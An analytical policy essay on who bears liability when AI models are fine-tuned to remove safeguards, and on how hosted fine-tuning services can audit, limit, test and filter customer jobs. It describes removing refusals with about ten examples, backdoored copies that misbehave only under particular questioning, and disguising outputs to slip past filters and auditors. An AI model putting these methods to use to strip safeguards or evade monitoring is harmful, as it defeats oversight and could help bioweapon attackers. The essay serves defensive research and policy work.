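American courts have long disagreed about whether a manufacturer should pay for injuries that happen after somebody disables a product's safety feature. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory worker's hand was caught in a plastic-molding machine after his employer had cut a hole in its safety gate. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer wasn't liable, even though it had known what the employer was doing to the gate, because the machine had been safe when it was sold. Judge Abdus-Salaam wrote in *Hoover v New Holland N. Am., Inc* (2014) that this substantial-modification defense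 applies no matter how foreseeable the change was.

*Robinson* looks very favorable to AI developers. Someone who fine-tunes a model to remove its refusals is deliberately bypassing a safety feature, and the developer could argue that the model was safe when released.

But the defense works only if the safety feature was reasonably designed. In *Hoover*, a farmer had removed the plastic shield from a machine for digging post holes after years of hitting the ground broke it, and he hadn't bought a $40 replacement. He later lent the machine to a friend, whose 16-year-old stepdaughter lost an arm when her jacket caught in it. The court upheld a verdict of about $8.8 million, with 67% of the fault assigned to companies that made or sold the machine and 30% to the farmer. Abdus-Salaam reasoned that the farmer hadn't disabled a working shield, since it had already failed, arguably because it was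 too weak for ordinary use. In dissent, Judge Robert Smith argued that the machine had been safe with its shield on and that the farmer had ignored clear warnings.

Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data can similarly weaken a model's refusals. If that happened to a school's AI tutor and a pupil came to harm, the school could argue that the refusals had failed in normal use. A terrorist who trained the model on harmful examples would be more like the employer who cut the gate.

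Another exception covers products that the manufacturer deliberately designs for use without a safety feature. A company that sold a helpful-only version of its model would struggle to defend itself by arguing that buyers had removed the refusals. It is less clear whether selling a fine-tuning service is similar, since the company may forbid harmful training and screen for it.

A manufacturer may also have to warn people about a change that it had no duty to prevent. In *Liriano v. Hobart Corp* (1998), the New York Court of Appeals ruled that the substantial-modification defense doesn't always rule out such a claim. Luis Liriano, aged 17, had been working in a grocery store for a week when he lost his hand and lower forearm in a meat grinder. His employer had removed the guard. Hobart, the manufacturer, had attached it with three rivets, which had to be broken to get it off. But the grinder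 had no label warning that it was dangerous to use without the guard, and Hobart knew that other buyers had removed theirs. Before the appeals, a jury had assigned 5% of the fault to Hobart and 95% to the employer.

A federal appeals court later upheld Hobart's liability. It reasoned that even if the danger was obvious, a label could have told workers that a safer option existed. Bowbeer and Killoran (1999), in *Liriano v. Hobart Corp*, objected that the court had assumed the label would work, although Liriano couldn't read English. A warning that fine-tuning can weaken refusals would cost a developer almost nothing and might lead a school to retest its tutor, but it wouldn't stop a deliberate attacker.

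Outside New York, foreseeability usually matters more. The comments to the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of American law, say that manufacturers can be liable for foreseeable misuse, alteration and modification. *When Is Misuse Reasonably Foreseeable?* (In Compliance Magazine) reports that courts have treated disabling a machine's safety devices as foreseeable, but throwing a beer bottle at a utility pole as unforeseeable. One court said that the standard excludes "the far reaches of pessimistic imagination". A misuse can also become foreseeable after a product goes on sale, as reports of it accumulate. *Foreseeability and the Erosion of the Material Alteration Defense* (Wilensky, Schaerf and Kelly, 2014) says that *Hoover* brought New York closer to other states.

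By this standard, a developer today could hardly call the removal of refusals unforeseeable, because researchers have been publishing cheap ways to do it since 2023. The developer would have a better defense if an attacker had used rare data to teach the model a new skill. Even if a modification was foreseeable, an injured person would usually have to show that a safer design was practical, as the plaintiff's expert did in *Hoover* by proposing a steel shield. For AI, the safer design might be a model trained on filtered data, as in *Deep Ignorance*.

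### Europe's new liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then makes it available to others, counts as its manufacturer. The original manufacturer remains liable for defects that existed before the modification.

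A modification is substantial if it passes a threshold in the relevant product-safety rules. Where those rules set no threshold, it is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer didn't foresee in its initial risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

Basing the test on the manufacturer's own assessment gives developers a reason to ignore fine-tuning. Suppose one developer tests what fine-tuning can do to its model and describes the results, while another ignores the subject. A company that later fine-tunes the second model seems more likely to count as its new manufacturer, because the original developer's assessment didn't foresee the change. The careless developer might therefore find it easier to shift responsibility. Courts can limit this advantage by holding that a model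 was defective from the start if it didn't allow for reasonably foreseeable use.

An objective test would avoid the problem. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a model bill on AI liability. It defines a change to a frontier model as a "substantial alteration" only if the developer couldn't reasonably have foreseen its effect on the model's capabilities, behavior or risks, and if the change was the proximate cause of the harm. A risk wouldn't count as unforeseeable just because the developer failed to look for it. An article summarized by Private Law Theory likewise proposes an objective standard of foreseeability for cases where fine-tuning expands what a model can do, and bases responsibility on who can control the process.

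Other scholars question how far product liability can reach. In a law review article, Ramakrishnan discusses open-source release as one limit on its scope and considers what happens when a company couldn't pay for mass harm. The EU directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Courts may have to decide whether a company is acting commercially when it publishes weights for free but hopes to profit from them indirectly.

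Williams and colleagues write that governments that don't want new regulations could, among other options, clarify how ordinary liability law applies to people who modify models. They point out that these people may be better able to foresee the risks they introduce, and that a contract can change which company bears the cost. A court judgment or a contract would do little to restrain an attacker who stays anonymous.

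### Which test suits fine-tuning?

Gun and nuclear rules are mainly about the difficulty of conversion, while product liability asks more about the maker's conduct.

| Rule | What decides the matter | What happens if the product qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Gun Control Act | Whether conversion is quick and easy enough | The seller needs a license, serial numbers and background checks |
| California's AB 1127 | A named part, plus easy conversion | Licensed dealers can't sell the pistol |
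| IAEA safeguards | How long a prepared country would need | Inspectors aim to detect a diversion sooner |
| *Robinson* and *Hoover* | Whether the safety feature was well designed when sold | The maker may have to pay, even if somebody later removed the feature |
| *Restatement (Third)* | Whether the maker could reasonably foresee the change | The maker may have had to design against it or warn about it |

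B\*, the threshold cost of fine-tuning, is a conversion cost, like the gunsmith's hours. A limit on B\* would be useful before release because an assessor can try to measure it. Foreseeability usually becomes an issue only after somebody has been hurt, which is too late to prevent an epidemic. But a developer still needs some idea of what is foreseeable to decide which attacks to include when measuring B\*.

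Any fixed limit also gives companies a reason to stop just short of it. Polymer80 sold an unfinished pistol frame that differed from a complete one mainly in a few plastic tabs and undrilled holes. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) predicts similar behavior under the EU's AI Act. To avoid making a "substantial modification," a company might steer a system with prompts instead of fine-tuning it, even if the effect were the same. Rules based on the resulting danger would be harder to evade than rules based on the method.

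### Copies, falling costs and hosts

Each gun kit has to be assembled separately. At 21 minutes each, 1,000 Polymer80 kits would take 350 hours. If someone fine-tunes an open-weight model for $50,000 and publishes the result, 1,000 other people can copy it for almost nothing, so the average cost is about $50 each. The time or money needed for a conversion may therefore be enough to reassure us about a gun but far too little to reassure us about published weights.

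Costs also fall after a product goes on sale. Justice Gorsuch noted that in 1968 the equipment for making a gun at home was too expensive for most people, and that 3D printing and reinforced plastics have since changed this. Because Congress wrote "readily" instead of a dollar amount, the Act could cover kits that nobody had imagined. An AI law could use a similarly flexible word, but this would help only if regulators could still act after they changed their judgment of a model. They could stop a company from selling a hosted model, but they couldn't recall published weights.

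Hosted fine-tuning differs from most gun sales because the developer takes part in the conversion. The developer is like a gunsmith who modifies customers' pistols in his own workshop. He can refuse a job, inspect the finished gun and keep it if he doesn't like the result, but he can't plausibly blame the change on somebody else. The defense in *Robinson* applies to changes made after a product leaves the manufacturer's hands, and the EU directive shifts responsibility for changes outside the manufacturer's control, but a hosted model stays on the developer's computers throughout.

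Liability law would tend to give the strongest defense to developers that publish their weights, because they have given up control, and the weakest to those that keep supervising their models. That may be a fair way to divide the cost of an injury, but it would be a poor way to decide which releases need more demanding tests.

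## What follows for offering customers fine-tuning?

A developer that sells fine-tuning chooses which models to offer, what customers may do to them and how closely to check the results. As of late 2026, the leading companies mostly offer older or smaller models, and OpenAI is about to stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs.

### What customers can tune in late 2026

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service in stages. On 7 May 2026, it stopped accepting jobs from organizations that had never run one. On 2 July, it also shut out organizations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. On 6 January 2027, it will stop accepting new jobs from the remaining customers.

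Tuned copies will keep working only until OpenAI retires the models they came from. OpenAI scheduled the tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini to shut down on 23 October 2026 in an earlier notice, *Deprecations*, and those of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to follow on 14 January 2027. A customer who tunes GPT-4.1 just before the tuning deadline will have little more than a week to use the copy, unless OpenAI agrees to provide dedicated capacity.

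OpenAI says it is ending self-serve fine-tuning because customers now need it less. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes a company email telling developers that newer models follow instructions much better and that prompting is now "cheaper and faster". There is no public evidence that misuse influenced the decision, although researchers had repeatedly used the service to remove models' refusals.

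Despite the closure, customers can buy fine-tuning for OpenAI's models from Microsoft. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* lists GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, with GPT-5 in private preview. Microsoft plans to keep tuned copies of GPT-4o running until 31 March 2027.

Google offers customers reinforcement fine-tuning on more recent models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, according to Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models*. Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash in May 2026. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list three newer Flash models released since then, along with Gemini 4 Argon, which Google calls its frontier model.

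Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lets customers fine-tune one Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku, according to AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*. Customers can also fine-tune Amazon's Nova models and several of Meta's open-weight Llama models.

| Seller | Most advanced hosted model customers can tune | How far behind |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, for existing customers | GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | About 17 months older than GPT-6 Astra |
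| Microsoft | GPT-5 (August 2025), in private preview | About 13 months older than GPT-6 Astra |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026) | About five months older than Gemini 4 Argon, and from a lighter range |
| Anthropic, through AWS | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | About 30 months older than Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Amazon | Nova 2 Lite | AWS lists no larger model of the same generation |

Of these models, GPT-5 deserves the closest attention, because OpenAI released it shortly after starting to treat ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology. The others are further behind the frontier or belong to lighter model lines, so attackers probably have less to gain from fine-tuning them.

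Services that tune open-weight models have no such gap, since customers can tune whatever the developer published. In March 2026, AWS added 12 open-weight models, including the larger gpt-oss model, to its SageMaker service (*Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models*, 2026). Turning away a malicious customer achieves less here, because that person can download the same weights and train them elsewhere. But the service still makes an attack easier for a novice. When AWS extended reinforcement fine-tuning to open-weight models on its Bedrock service in February 2026, it advertised that customers don't need deep machine-learning expertise. A host that screens fine-tuning jobs can at least avoid supplying that expertise to attackers.

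### What each standard would allow

Suppose a developer is considering offering customers fine-tuning for three hosted models, J, K and L. The capability threshold is a score of 60% on a biology test. The scores are invented.

| Model | As released | With refusals removed | Worst copy a customer could train |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 2% | 45% | 52% |
| K | 2% | 55% | 65% |
| L | 2% | 70% | 75% |

If models are judged only by their behavior as released, the developer can offer fine-tuning for all three. Fine-tuning is then an ordinary product feature, like a longer context window, and needs no separate safety assessment. But the 2% scores depend on refusals, which a customer may be able to remove for a few dollars.

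If a model is judged by its worst fine-tuned version, the developer can freely offer fine-tuning only for J. It could offer K or L only with safeguards that still work after customers have trained the model. Refusals wouldn't count, because fine-tuning can remove them.

If the developer judges the whole service, J is still the easiest to justify. For K and L, the decision depends on how often the safeguards fail and how much harm a failure could cause.

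K is the model a developer is most likely to misjudge. L passes the threshold once its refusals are removed, so its developer should already have built strong filters and monitoring. K stays below the threshold until somebody also trains it on biology, so its developer may never have needed these protections, but would need them once it sold fine-tuning. OpenAI's framework lists enabling fine-tuning among the changes that can reopen an assessment. A new assessment could catch this problem, but only if the testers trained K on biology as well as removing its refusals.

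### Screening and auditing the training data

Davies and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found that harmless-looking training data can introduce harmful behavior, so a provider can't rely only on screening the data.

The auditor that Egler and colleagues described in October 2025 also questions the models. It ran on Claude Sonnet 4, audited every job 20 times, and rated the job's risk from 0 to 10 each time. With a cutoff of 9, it flagged the job in 90 of the 160 audits of malicious jobs, a detection rate of 56.2%, and in one of the 100 audits of harmless jobs, a false-positive rate of 1%. It caught every attack at least once.

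An auditor that could only read the fine-tuning data caught 23.1% of the attacks, while one that could only question the models caught 1.4% at the same false-positive rate. Many malicious copies are trained to misbehave only when questioned in a particular way, and the auditor needs the data to work out what that way is. A provider that tests only the finished copy is therefore likely to miss them.

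The 56.2% detection rate, however, depends on accepting one false alarm. When the researchers set the cutoff high enough to avoid it, the auditor caught only 6.2% of the attacks. Repeating the audit seems to help. In another experiment, a second-stage auditor reviewed the findings of ten ordinary audits and could investigate further. Using only the data and the two models, it caught 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single audit with the same tools.

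Some of the auditor's suspicions about harmless jobs were reasonable. The model tuned on Kashmiri sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers weren't very useful. A provider could treat such a result as a fault to repair before the customer gets the model, instead of as evidence of an attack. False alarms would then do less harm, so the provider could use a lower cutoff for flagging jobs.

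Attackers will also adapt once they know a provider uses such an auditor. Egler and colleagues tried to distract their auditor with misleading training data and failed, but they expect a more sophisticated attacker might succeed. Their audits ran for only about 20 steps, so longer ones might catch more.

The study covered only supervised fine-tuning, so its finding that an auditor caught 56.2% of attacks may not hold for reinforcement fine-tuning, where the auditor has no sample answers to read. Google lets customers write the grading program for reinforcement fine-tuning themselves, and in September 2026 it released a preview that lets them set up these jobs from its web console.

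### Limiting methods and training length

A provider can restrict the training itself. Microsoft uses only low-rank adaptation. Google also trains adapters but lets customers choose their size. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* explains that a larger adapter can learn more complex tasks but needs more data and time. A provider worried about added ability could therefore offer only small adapters on its most capable models.

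These limits do little to protect refusals. OpenAI and Microsoft both require at least ten training examples, the same number that Qi and colleagues used to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. Microsoft says ten examples aren't enough to noticeably influence a model's responses, which may be true of ordinary customization but wasn't of that attack. If a provider capped the number of examples low enough to prevent such attacks, hardly any honest customer could use the service.

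A limit on training length is more useful against someone trying to add knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, the biology attack used about 305 million tokens over two passes through the data. Honest customers often need far less. Google recommends at least 100 to 500 examples, and a customer with 500 examples of 1,000 tokens each could make ten passes with 5 million tokens. A limit of 20 million tokens would not affect that customer, but it would restrict an attacker to about a fifteenth of the training used in *Deep Ignorance*.

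The provider has to apply the limit to a copy's whole training history. Microsoft caps each training file at 512 MB, and the biology documents would probably need about 600 MB (at four characters per token). But Microsoft and Google both let customers tune a copy again, so a cap on one file or one job doesn't limit the total. Microsoft also lets customers move saved copies between subscriptions, so a provider that counted training by account would lose track of a copy whenever it moved.

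The provider can also withhold some fine-tuning methods. For example, if a model is close to a threshold in hacking, the provider might offer supervised fine-tuning but not reinforcement fine-tuning, because a program can easily check whether a hacking attempt worked. This would most affect customers with difficult tasks that a computer can grade, since reinforcement fine-tuning is best suited to those tasks.

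### Testing copies and filtering their answers

A provider can test each fine-tuned copy before the customer can use it. Microsoft already does some of this. When a customer pauses a fine-tuning job on an OpenAI model, Microsoft runs safety evaluations before it makes the partly trained copy available.

The provider should test every copy of the model that the customer can use, because one fine-tuning job can produce several. OpenAI saves a copy after each pass through the data and makes the last three available. Wang and colleagues found that most of the safety loss from harmless data came late in training, so an early copy could pass a test that the final one would fail.

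Most tests of tuned copies measure whether the copies still refuse harmful requests. These tests are useful, especially for customers such as a school that has accidentally weakened its AI tutor's refusals. For a model like K, the provider also has to test whether the training has made it more capable in biology. The provider could run a short multiple-choice test on every copy and save more thorough tests for copies whose scores had risen.

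Filters that check a model's answers are outside its weights, so fine-tuning can't remove them. That makes them more useful than refusals on a hosted service. But an attacker can train a copy to disguise its answers, and a filter that has never encountered the disguise may let them through. The provider could improve its chances of catching them by giving the filter whatever the auditor learned from the training data. Egler and colleagues left monitoring of customers' requests to future work, so their results don't show how much a filter would add.

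Filters also cause trouble for some of the customers who benefit most from fine-tuning. A drug company may want a model that discusses toxins freely, and a security company may want one that writes exploits. A provider that relaxes the filter for them has to rely more on knowing who they are.

### Filtering the pretraining data

A developer can also leave hazardous material out of the model's original training. In *Deep Ignorance*, this resisted fine-tuning much longer than safeguards added later. It suits hosted fine-tuning particularly well because an attacker needs a large amount of specialized text to restore the missing knowledge. A provider can spot that much biology text far more easily than ten cleverly chosen examples, and a limit on training length may block the attack altogether. An attacker fine-tuning open weights avoids both the provider's checks and the limit.

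However, the developer has to decide how to filter the training data before it trains the model, perhaps a year before it offers fine-tuning. Filtering also makes the model less useful to honest biologists. The best evidence for filtering comes from models with only 6.9 billion weights. Filtering would also be harder to apply to hacking, because a model needs many of the same skills to write and repair ordinary software.

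### A safety case for a hypothetical service

Murphy and colleagues want developers to provide a kind of assurance case called a safety case. Suppose a company wants to sell supervised fine-tuning for model J. It filtered hazardous biology out of J's pretraining data and will limit each copy to 20 million tokens of further training. The safety case has to show that the service won't give any customer a copy that reaches the biology threshold of 60%.

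| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| No copy can get more than 20 million tokens of training | Records of each copy's full training history, and failed attempts by testers to exceed the limit | A way to move or combine copies without the company counting their earlier training |
| No copy within the limit reaches 60% | Testers with expert data, a search tool and no screening reached 52%, and the company adds a margin of six points | Another team reaches 54% within the same limit |
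| Audits catch most malicious jobs | Results on attacks that the auditor's designers hadn't seen | A new kind of attack that the auditor usually misses |
| Filters block most dangerous answers | Tests of the filters on maliciously tuned copies, not only on the original J | A disguise that gets past both the audit and the filters |
| The company will notice if the case stops being true | New tests every six months, a watch on published research, and the ability to shut down copies | A much better training method spreads before the next test |

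The argument depends mostly on the second claim. If it is true, an attacker who gets past the audits and filters still has a copy below the threshold. The testers worked without screening so that their result wouldn't depend on the company catching anybody. The audits and filters give some protection in case the testers missed a better attack, and they reduce lesser harms such as phishing.

The company needs the claim about the training limit to support the 52% result, because an attacker with 15 times as much training might score much higher. It also needs to justify the six-point margin, which it could base on the error in the test and on how much its own scores rose as its testers tried new methods. If the scores were still rising when the testers stopped, six points would probably be too few.

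The case also depends on 60% being the score at which a model becomes dangerous. If a copy that scores 50% could already give a novice serious help, the company could prove every claim in the table and still cause a disaster.

This case wouldn't work for model L, which scores 70% as soon as its refusals are gone. The company would have to rely on its controls instead, and show that they hardly ever fail.

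Suppose again that 20 attackers try each year and that the audits miss 44% of them. To keep successful biological attacks to one in a thousand years, the company would have to stop all but about 0.011% of the attackers who get past the audits. Testers could try to show this by simulating attacks. If none of n independent attempts succeeds, they can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3/n, so they would need about 26,000 realistic attempts without a success. Even then, a real attacker might think of something that none of the testers had tried.

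One phishing success a year might be tolerable, in which case the company could let through about 11% of those attackers. Twenty-seven failed attempts in a row would be enough to show that the share getting through is no higher than that.

A company can plausibly test whether its controls are good enough against modest harms, but not whether they would prevent a rare catastrophe. No good evidence currently justifies letting everyone with an account fine-tune a model that could seriously help somebody make a biological weapon. The company could still argue that attackers can get the same help from open-weight models, but it would have to show that those models are equally capable after fine-tuning.

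A developer could restrict fine-tuning without closing the service. It could offer fine-tuning only to customers it has vetted, as Google does with access to a version of Gemini 4 Argon for defensive cybersecurity. Or it could offer fine-tuning only on its weaker models, which is close to what Google and Anthropic do now, though perhaps for other reasons.
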